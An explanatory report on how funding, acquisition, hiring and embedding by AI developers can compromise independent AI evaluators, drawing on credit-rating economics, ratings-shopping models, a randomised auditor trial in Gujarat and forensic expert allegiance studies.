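# What Happens to Independent AI Evaluators When Developers Fund, Buy or Hire Them

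## Independent evaluators and the ways developers can take control of them

Independent AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models built by others, or review how the builders handle safety. Developers are the companies that build and sell the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Customers, insurers and lawmakers rely on what evaluators publish because they can see little of what happens inside a developer. But evaluators also depend on developers, which decide whether to give them access to unreleased models. Developers can also offer evaluators money and jobs, or buy them outright. Other industries have long faced the question of whether such ties affect what evaluators find and publish, but it is fairly new in AI.

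### What an outside evaluation involves

At its simplest, an evaluation is a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring the answers. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and others measure behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Such an evaluation checks whether the model did the right thing given a particular input. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, which safeguards to release with it and what the next round of safety training should target. According to Anthropic, when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on evaluations someone built.

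The people who evaluate an AI model very often work for its developer. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop held by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, described three jobs that outside evaluators may do. They may check the developer's work, for example by rerunning a test on which the model fell just short of a danger threshold, or by examining whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They may investigate the same question with their own methods. Or they may provide specialists the developer lacks, which makes them more like contractors than independent checks.

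Developers usually commission the evaluations themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest "entirely" on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. This is slightly overstated, because anyone can test a product that is on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments use only public information and public products. Such assessments cannot establish how a developer ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Lawmakers may soon require audits. LAist's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. An audit requirement does not by itself determine who chooses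 the auditor or who pays.

### Who the evaluators are

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the best-known nonprofit evaluator. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It relies on donations and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Commercial evaluators charge for their testing. Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argued that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo asks the companies it tests to pay market rates.

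A benchmark maker writes a fixed set of tests and runs many models through them. Stanford's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) tested 24 language models on five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, such as fraud and harassment. Benchmark makers need the least from developers of any evaluators, because ordinary paid access to a released model is often enough.

Governments have their own institutes, such as the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Public funding frees an institute from relying on developers' fees, but it doesn't guarantee openness. Kaiyom and colleagues noted that UK AISI had published results for five language models without naming them.

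The last group of evaluators is consultancies. Accenture is now one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Consultancies typically sell many other services, so they may also be selling some to the company they are judging, which is rarely a concern with a small nonprofit. The field is loosely defined. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* counts as evaluators both technical testers and firms that bring in doctors or hiring managers to judge a system in their own line of work.

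### What an evaluator needs from the developer

An evaluator that wants to test more than the public product needs access to the model itself, preferably before release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works towards an answer.

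Evaluators also need computing credits. Developers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and long tests use many tokens. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them.

A reviewer of a company's safety practices also depends on its internal documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. For that review, METR had a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic cut from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

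Developers attach conditions to this access, and the evaluator needs permission to publish. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they have, and they refer to it by a codename. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what outside assessors find before they publish it. Brundage and colleagues found that developers mostly grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

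A developer can give an evaluator less of any of these things next time, and the evaluator may think about that even if the developer makes no threat.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact when the party it judges does not sway its judgement. It is independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew about all its ties would still trust that judgement. An evaluator can have either without the other. A tester whose sister works at the developer may still be fair, and a tester with no ties may be too timid to criticise the developer.

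Institutions that manage conflicts of interest mostly focus on how an interest could appear. Under the staff policy of Royal Holloway (2025), a college of the University of London, a conflict exists if an interest could reasonably be perceived as affecting someone's ability to decide impartially, whether or not anyone was actually influenced. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* distinguishes a conflict from the appearance of one and treats neither as a sign of wrongdoing. AI evaluators have adopted the same approach. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, covers relationships that could "impact or appear to impact" its findings, and METR undertakes to mitigate its conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

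The appearance of independence matters, even if the ultimate concern is whether the findings are right, because nobody can inspect a judgement for bias directly, and the person making it may not notice the bias either. It is possible, however, to list an evaluator's ties to developers.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. This is a serious concern about appearance, but on its own it doesn't show whether METR ever softened a finding.

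Outsiders can also distrust an evaluator for reasons other than its ties to developers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that several evaluators had been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, thinks the two worries are hard to separate, and complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the same charities, donors and people turn up on both sides.

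### Four ties

Funding is the most familiar tie between evaluators and developers. It includes fees, donations and things that save the evaluator money, such as free tokens, so an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still have this tie.

A developer gets the most complete control by buying the evaluator, either directly or through a company it controls. It can then decide what the evaluator works on. Some purchases are acqui-hires, deals made mainly to obtain the staff, and the product often ends afterward. It may not matter much to people who relied on the product whether the evaluator becomes biased or is discontinued.

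Developers can influence individual evaluators by hiring them. People move between evaluators and developers in both directions, a pattern known as the revolving door. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and now runs Guidelight, an AI standards organisation. Bak-Coleman (2026) also points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a job offer during an evaluation gives the tester a reason to please the company, even if the tester never takes the job.

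Contract work inside the developer is the newest of the four in AI. An embedded evaluator is an outside team with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described six people using company equipment and workspace. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in the company's offices on the company's laptops knows far more than an outsider could, but it depends on the company operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks for contract terms meant to contain the problem, including full editorial control for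 the evaluator.

If any of these ties goes far enough, it leads to absorption, meaning the evaluator is no longer separate from the developer. A purchase does this in a day, and hiring can do it over a year or two if enough staff leave. Dependence can also lead to absorption, which is then much harder to spot because the evaluator keeps its name, website and board. A rough test is whether the evaluator could continue its work if the developer cut it off tomorrow.

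### What a tie can change

A tie to a developer may alter an evaluator's judgement, its method (what it tests, how, and where it sets the thresholds), or what it publishes. It can alter one of these without affecting the others, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a small testing firm gets most of its income from one developer. The firm has 100 break-in tasks and rates any model that solves 50 or more as high risk. The developer's new model solves 54 with ten tries at each task, but 38 with only one. A firm that didn't depend on the developer would allow ten tries, since a real attacker can try again. It would then rate the model high risk and publish all the results.

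A developer's money can affect an evaluator's judgement, its method or what it publishes, without changing the other two. The firm might run all ten tries and publish the 54 in full, but change its judgement by deciding that four tasks over the line is within the noise and rating the model "moderate". It might instead change the method by allowing a single try, get 38, then apply its rule honestly and publish every detail of what it did. Or it might run the ten tries, conclude that the model is high risk and tell the developer so clearly, but agree to leave that result out of the public version.

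The three differ in how easy they are to catch. Any reader can question the soft rating, because the 54 and the 50 appear together on the page. Only a reader who knows enough about attackers would ask why the firm stopped at one try. Readers can't question the missing result, because they never see it. The single try could also happen without bad faith, for example if the free credits ran out.

Evaluators know about the last of these problems. METR prefaced its *Frontier Risk Report* with a statement that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where explicitly noted. That statement is useful only to readers who already trust METR's judgement.

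### Why other industries are worth a look, and where they mislead

Evidence about AI evaluators goes back only a few years, and much of it is in contracts that outsiders cannot read. Three older industries have the same basic arrangement and far more data, and each is useful for studying a different part of the problem. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. The agency's product is a grade, so ratings are mostly useful for studying judgement. Drug makers pay for the trials of their own drugs, and often hire a contract research organisation to run them. Trials are more useful for studying method and publication, because a sponsor can influence a study's design and what happens to its results. Software companies pay outsiders to break into their systems, and security testing has a long history of larger firms buying some of those outsiders and of disputes over disclosure.

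The comparison with credit rating agencies holds only in part, because AI evaluators have very few clients. A large rating agency has thousands of issuers, so a quarrel with one puts little of its business at risk. METR lists five developers, including several of the companies whose models matter most, so a quarrel with one puts a fifth of its partners at risk. Developers also have limited choice, since the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously, and a developer that wants a more lenient evaluator will not find many alternatives. Evaluators are still in the weaker position, because they cannot evaluate unreleased models without developers, while developers can go without an outside evaluation where no law requires one.

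The other difference is that AI evaluation has no settled standard for a correct result. Credit ratings can be checked against bond defaults, and drugs against whether patients in a trial recover. A security tester who breaks into a system has proved that it is vulnerable, though one who finds no way in has proved much less. Standards for AI are still being developed. Kaiyom and colleagues cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The Frontier Model Forum conceded in 2025 that the lack of technical standards made results hard to compare. The international network to which UK AISI belongs finished its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026.

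This makes bias hard to detect. A researcher who suspects a credit rating agency of inflating its ratings can compare them with later defaults. Nobody can check a verdict that a model carries a low risk of catastrophe in the same way, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk is low or moderate. In the invented case above, 38 and 54 are both accurate measurements, and no later event would show an outsider which one the firm should have reported.

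## Economic models of a tester paid or owned by the tested

Nobody can check most AI safety verdicts against later events, but we can work out when an evaluator would have a reason to distort one. Economists did this for credit rating agencies after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when huge numbers of highly rated securities turned out to be risky. Jeon and Lovo's *Credit Rating Industry* (2013), a survey of the theory, reports downgrades of 36,346 slices of pooled debt that Moody's had rated. The agencies told their critics that deliberate laxity would put their reputations at too much risk. Much of the theory is about when concern for reputation is enough to keep an agency from being lax.

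### What a tester risks by softening a result

A tester that softens a bad result keeps a client it might have lost, but risks being exposed and losing other business. If the tester cares only about money, it will soften the result when the future fees it keeps are larger than the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of the business it would lose.

Suppose a testing firm has ten clients, each worth $3 million in future fees. One client's product fails a test, and that client will leave if the firm reports the failure. Softening the report would save the $3 million, but exposure would ruin the firm and cost it the whole $30 million. The average loss from softening is $30 million times the chance of exposure, so softening is more profitable than honesty only if that chance is below 10%.

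Now suppose that the client with the failed product supplies 60% of the same $30 million. Softening the report saves $18 million. If exposure would cost the firm all its income, softening is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. The break-even chance in this case always equals the client's share of the firm's income. If exposure would cost only half the business, the firm would lose $15 million by being exposed and $18 million by telling the truth, so softening would be more profitable even if exposure were certain.

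An honest report doesn't always lose the client. If the big client would leave only one time in three, an honest report costs the tester $6 million on average, and the break-even chance falls from 60% to 20%. A long contract that the client can't cancel over a bad result would lower that chance further.

The same calculation applies to an evaluator that takes no fees but needs access to a developer's models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A nonprofit that lost access could not do its work, which may matter more to its staff than money.

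The chance of exposure is the hardest number to estimate for AI. Mahmoud Elamin, in work for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared ratings that nobody can ever verify with ratings that investors have some chance of verifying. In his model, a rater whose work nobody can verify never reveals what it knows in equilibrium, where no party would gain by changing its own behaviour. If there is any chance of verification, however small, a rater that cares enough about its future income is honest. Outsiders can verify a score on a set of break-in tasks if they can rerun the tasks, but it is much less clear that they can verify a verdict of "low catastrophic risk".

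### When a good reputation is worth spending

An audience forms its opinion of a tester gradually, from a record of verdicts and outcomes, whereas the sum above treats reputation as a fixed amount of money. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models this gradual process with a single rating agency. The agency may be committed to the truth regardless of profit, or it may be an opportunist that gives whatever rating earns it the most over time. Investors can't tell which, so its reputation is the probability they assign to its being committed. The agency earns a fee only for a high rating, because a project with a low one never goes ahead, and the fee rises with its reputation.

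Concern for its reputation keeps an opportunistic rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, there is always some chance that it will be lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time.

A better reputation can make a rater less honest. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010), which extends the model to two agencies, gives a formula for how investors revise their opinion of an agency. The formula suggests that this is partly because a failed project does less damage to an agency investors already trust. Suppose half of all projects are good, good projects fail one time in five, bad ones always fail, and an opportunistic agency would give every project a good rating. If investors think an agency is 50% likely to be honest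 and a project it rated highly fails, their estimate drops to 14%. If they started at 95%, it drops only to 76%, because most of them attribute the failure to bad luck.

In Camanho and colleagues' numerical solutions, ratings are usually more inflated with two competing agencies than with one. Competition does discourage inflation, since an agency caught inflating would lose clients to its rival, and this effect is strongest when the two have similar reputations. But the agencies also have to share the market, so each has less future income to protect, and this usually matters more.

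*Rating the raters* is limited as a guide to AI mainly because its agency isn't paid when it gives a low rating, whereas an evaluator with a fixed fee risks only the next contract. The model also has just one agency. Its reputation depends on investors believing that some raters are indifferent to profit, which is perhaps more plausible for safety nonprofits than for Moody's.

Its point about outside income does apply to AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. The model implies that donations help if donors would withdraw them after a scandal. A donor who would keep paying regardless does not increase what the organisation would lose if exposed, but does make it easier to survive the loss of a client.

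Concern for reputation can itself distort results. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which a rater wants to look accurate but doubts its own evidence. If default is already very unlikely, the rater ignores a warning sign and gives the rating most likely to match the outcome. An AI evaluator with weak evidence of a rare catastrophe would have the same incentive to report low risk. Jeon and Lovo also describe a new rater that must build a reputation within a limited time to survive, so its promise to be truthful is not credible. This is a concern for AI evaluation because many evaluators are new.

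Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, question whether payment by the issuer is the problem. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. They point instead to regulators' reliance on ratings. Some distortion always remains in the model, however, because whoever buys a rating need not reveal it.

### Buyers who take ratings at face value

An inflated rating is valuable only if somebody believes it, so *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) divides investors into two groups. Sophisticated investors understand the rating agency's conflict of interest and discount its ratings. Trusting investors take a rating at face value, and if they see no rating, they keep their earlier opinion.

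In the game, the agency first announces its fee, then examines the bond and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad. It shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating. If the agency rated a bond good against its own evidence and the bond defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency's ratings from then on.

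As in the testing firm example, the agency inflates when the fee is larger than what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. The model also shows where the fee comes from. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from a grade that every bond gets, so the issuer will pay for an inflated grade only because trusting investors act on it. Suppose each tenth of the market that is trusting makes a top grade worth $1 million more to the issuer, and the agency expects to lose $5 million in reputation by inflating. The agency then inflates only if trusting investors make up more than half the market. Bolton and colleagues conclude that inflation is more likely in booms, when investors check less and defaults are rarer, and for large or repeat clients.

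Changing when the issuer pays the agency would only partly help. If the issuer pays the same fee upfront whatever the rating, the agency has no reason to inflate it. The issuer can still hide a rating it dislikes, so Bolton and colleagues add compulsory publication. But an agency that already has its money also has no reason to do careful work, and if nobody can observe its effort, issuers will expect a worthless rating and stop hiring it. A flat fee for an AI evaluation has the same problem unless someone checks the evaluator's methods.

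The weakest part of the model is its treatment of how lies are exposed. In the main version, Bolton and colleagues assume the size of the reputation cost. They also assume that a default lets investors tell a lie from an honest mistake, which they admit is "somewhat extreme". That assumption would be even more extreme in AI, because a developer's customers could see an AI model cause harm without knowing whether its evaluator had missed the danger or kept quiet about it.

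Buyers' trust in uncertified products seems to depend on the stakes. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) describes a laboratory market in which sellers could show buyers a certificate. In some versions, when neither seller showed one, buyers bought less than in a market where no certificates were available, evidently because they took a missing certificate as a bad sign. In a version with better products and less chance of a loss, more than 90% bought whether they saw a certificate or not. People who expect an AI product to be harmless may likewise ignore a missing evaluation.

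### Shopping among honest testers

Published results can be biased even if every tester is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that each agency gives an unbiased estimate with some random error. An issuer can privately obtain one or two ratings and choose which to publish. Publishing both raises the bond's price by reducing investors' uncertainty, but hiding a low rating raises the price by making the bond look better. The issuer therefore publishes both ratings when they are close and only the higher one when they differ enough.

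Suppose two testers score the same product, and each score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. That average is unbiased, so the bias in the higher score is half the expected gap.

The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of s√2, because the variances of independent errors add. The expected size of a normal variable with mean zero, ignoring its sign, is its standard deviation times √(2/π). The expected gap is therefore:

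s√2 × √(2/π) = 2s/√π

Half of this is s/√π, or about 0.56s. For the best of five scores, numerical integration gives about 1.16s.

These biases are large enough to change a verdict. The firm in the earlier example uses 100 break-in tasks and rates a model high risk if it solves 50 or more, so the developer wants a low score. If a model's true score is 52 and the standard deviation of the error is 4 tasks, a single test will put it below 50 about 31% of the time. If the developer commissions several tests and publishes only the lowest score, the rating will be wrong 52% of the time with two tests and 84% with five, even if every tester does honest work. The lowest of five scores averages about 47.

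The calculation assumes that the testers' errors are independent. Testers that use similar methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so their results will differ less and the developer will gain less by choosing among them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the bias from choosing the better of two results falls by half, to about 0.28s. A developer can also benefit from chance by trying several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best.

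Competition among rating agencies makes ratings shopping worse because each extra agency gives the issuer another chance at a favorable rating. Larger rating errors also make it worse, up to a point. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, bias grows as bonds become harder to rate, then vanishes when ratings are so unreliable that issuers no longer buy them.

The model depends heavily on investors not correcting for selection. If they knew that an issuer had published the better of two ratings, they could subtract 0.56s. Skreta and Veldkamp acknowledge that if investors were fully sophisticated, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would end up publishing every rating. They defend their assumption by arguing that bonds became complex faster than investors noticed, so investors were relying on experience with simpler bonds. This is reasonable for a new kind of product,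 such as AI models. Readers of an AI evaluation also can't make the correction if they don't know how many tests the developer commissioned.

Vague results can benefit the tester as well as the client. According to Jeon and Lovo, a rater that can commit in advance to a rating policy does best if its grades are somewhat imprecise, because broad grades attract clients who would do badly under exact ones. If the grades are too broad, investors ignore them and nobody pays for them. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) also finds that a certifier prefers more noise, and that noisy ratings can stay in wide use even if they do little more than separate the better half from the worse. A paid evaluator could therefore drift towards a method that rates nearly every client "moderate risk" without reporting a false result.

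### What changes when the developer owns the tester

None of these models includes a tester owned by the developer it tests, but their reasoning extends to that case. An independent tester gains from a flattering report only through fees, while an owner gains whatever the report adds to sales of its product, which may be far more. An owned tester also gets all its income from a single client, so by the rule above only the certainty of exposure would deter it. In practice the owner's reputation is also at stake, and a large developer may have more to lose from a scandal than a small testing firm.

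Ownership also creates a reason to refuse service to rivals. Suppose the tester earns $2 million a year in profit from testing its owner's competitors. If those competitors can't get a credible test elsewhere, some of their customers will switch to the owner, which is worth $5 million a year to it. The owner then does better by turning the competitors away. If another good tester is available, few customers will switch, and the owner would lose the $2 million for little gain. The harm therefore depends on how many capable testers are left. Competitors may also leave on their own to avoid showing unreleased products to a rival.

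### The case for bringing testing in-house

A serious economic argument for ownership is that a testing team inside the company can ask the engineers what data they used in training, which safeguards they tried and abandoned, and where they expect trouble. The developer may refuse to share this private information with an outside tester who also works for its competitors, and that tester then has to guess where to look.

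An inside team can also test earlier, so the engineers can change course if it finds a problem halfway through development. When an outsider finds the same problem just before release, the developer must choose between an expensive delay and releasing a product it knows is flawed. The inside team also doesn't have to win the next contract, although it does have to get along with its managers.

The developer also wants accurate results for its own use. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a flaw that would cost the developer $50 million after release, and that a fix costs $4 million. Releasing the model without the fix has an expected cost of $10 million, so a developer with no test should always pay for the fix. With an accurate test, it pays only when the flaw is there, which costs $0.8 million on average. The accurate test therefore saves the developer an average of $3.2 million, while a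 test that passes every model saves it nothing.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason for a developer to care about such flaws even if they mainly hurt its business customers. In its model, firms that build products on an AI system bear costs when the system is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. Competition among those firms generally increases investment in safety. A developer in this position has good reason to buy an excellent tester and act on its findings.

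The argument is much weaker for harm to people who aren't customers. If the developer bears only $2 million of the $50 million, either directly or through lower prices, it won't spend $4 million on the fix even when it knows about the flaw, so an accurate test is worth nothing to it. Fines or liability could change this by making the developer pay for more of the harm.

A developer that wants the truth for itself may still want outsiders to see a more flattering version. The argument for in-house testing is therefore strong on judgement and method but weak on publication. The public benefits if better private testing leads the developer to fix more flaws, but customers and lawmakers deciding whether to trust the product see only what the developer releases.

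### Two theories of what a future job does

The prospect of a job at the developer could make an evaluator's staff more lenient. Suppose a job there would pay a tester an extra $600,000 over three years, and a softer report would raise the chance of an offer from 10% to 20%. The softer report would then be worth an expected $60,000 to the tester. If it were exposed, much of the harm would fall on the tester's current employer. The tester may therefore have a reason to soften a result that the employer would want to report in full.

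The same prospect of a job with the developer could make staff stricter. If a developer wants to hire people who are good at finding flaws, testers can best impress it by finding some. On this theory, an ambitious tester works harder, and a ban on later employment would remove a reason to test well.

The outcome depends on what the developer is hiring for and on who can see the tester's work. Jeon and Lovo describe raters that have a reputation with issuers as well as with investors. Issuers know the quality of their own projects, so they can recognise leniency more easily than investors can. A tester who wants a job with a developer similarly has two audiences. The developer may know which flaw the tester found and left out, while the public sees only a competent report. The tester could even be strict with every other company and lenient with the one that might hire them.

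### Which predictions can be checked

Credit ratings are useful for testing the theories about judgement, because bonds eventually default or don't. If fees influence ratings, highly rated bonds from large clients should do worse than equally rated bonds from small ones, and ratings should be least reliable in booms. If issuers shop for ratings, bonds with only one published rating should do worse than bonds with several. Researchers have tested these predictions, and the results on shopping are mixed.

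For AI, predictions about conduct are the easiest to check. Outsiders can see whether an evaluator stopped serving its owner's competitors or published less after it was bought. If developers had to register each evaluation before it began, outsiders could also measure shopping by comparing the number of evaluations started with the number published. A researcher could test the theories about hiring by finding testers who later joined a developer and comparing their earlier reports on that developer with colleagues' reports on the same models. Leniency towards only the future employer would support the first theory, and unusually strict reports on every company would support the second.

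It is hard to tell whether payment changes an AI evaluator's verdict, because developers choose whom they pay and may choose evaluators who were already lenient. A researcher could compare paid and unpaid evaluators of the same model without knowing which of them was right, but a gap between the two groups could reflect the developers' choice rather than the money. The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to assign testers to clients at random and vary who pays.

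## Randomised experiments on who pays and chooses the examiner

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the economists ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned testers to clients at random and changed who paid the testers. Pollution suits such a trial because a second person can measure it again.

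### How Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and sample the plant's air emissions and waste water. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a firm's certification for inaccurate reports.

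However, many auditors could not have been doing the work for what they were paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time). Most of the plants made textiles, and a full audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees.

The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. By lottery, 240 of them kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four changes:

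- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor got a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges went back to measure a random fifth of the readings again. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

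Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants did

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. Plants complying as cheaply as possible would not explain this difference, because the back-checks would then have shown the same bunching just under the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

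Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings across all pollutants met the limit, but 56% of back-checks did. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new system were just below the limit, against 14% of back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when working under the new system. Honest auditors replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

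Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for plants less than 1.5 times over.

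Choosing the auditor for a client doesn't help if the client can avoid submitting the report, and the new system made no significant difference to how many plants filed no audit. In any year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group didn't file one, although the official penalty was closure. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file.

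### Why the trial can't show which change worked

The plants in the new system got all four changes at once, so comparing the two groups shows only their combined effect. Measuring the effect of each change separately would have required more groups, such as one with random assignment but the old pay and another with pooled pay but no back-checks. Testing every combination of the four changes would have taken 16 groups, with about 30 plants in each.

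Some of the changes might also have no effect on their own. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from a pool still benefits from being known as lenient. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that, in AI, paying the same fee whatever the result isn't enough if the auditor thinks future work or access depends on a favourable one. And if nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing figures.

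When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the start of the same year, so something else that changed for them then could be responsible. The back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too.

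The trial combined payment from a common pool with random assignment, back-checks and a bonus. It is good evidence for changing all of these together, but much weaker evidence for changing only who pays. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, leaves out the other three changes when it summarises the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when paid from a common pool of government money instead of by the firms. The money in the pool also came from funds raised for the study, not from the government.

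An AI regulator could copy the back-checks for task scores, but less easily for verdicts about overall risk. Duflo and colleagues also note that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This probably applies to AI developers, whose systems take a long time to understand.

### Experts who scored the same files for opposite sides

Gujarat's auditors must often have known that their figures were false. But an expert whose work depends on judgement could favour a client without inventing anything. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie and colleagues, 2013) tested this on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts and are often paid by one side. Lawyers look for experts who are likely to support their case, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual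 Crime* explains, so a difference between the two sides' experts in real trials may only reflect whom each side hired. Murrie's team avoided this problem by assigning each expert to a side at random.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the experiment. The researchers offered experts free training in two risk assessment tools if they agreed to return later and score case files for $400. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence, and then scored the files of three or four sex offenders. The three main files were the same for everyone. Only four experts guessed that the consultation was fake.

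Clinicians use one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, to rate an offender's psychopathic traits. The other, the Static-99R, estimates the risk of reoffending and is more standardised. On the checklist, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person are within two points of each other 92% of the time.

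*An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect sizes as 0.55 to 0.85 on the checklist. An effect size here is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if there were no effect. On the Static-99R, the effects were 0.14 to 0.42 and weren't statistically significant.

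The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's checklist score was more than six points higher, which should happen by chance less than 3% of the time. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* points out that not every expert was biased.

All the experts got the same fee, so this experiment can't show what a larger fee would do. It varied which side they worked for, but the assignment came with a pep talk from the lawyer, so this experiment also combines two influences and can't separate their effects. No group worked for a neutral party, so nobody can tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both.

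Selection also matters. According to Short, a 2016 survey of 206 forensic psychologists found that those less supportive of the death penalty were more likely to take capital cases only from the defence or the court. In 23 real trials in Texas, an earlier study by Murrie's team found an effect of 1.03 on the checklist, larger than any in the experiment. Selection could explain the difference, but so could real experts' longer contact with the lawyers who hire them.

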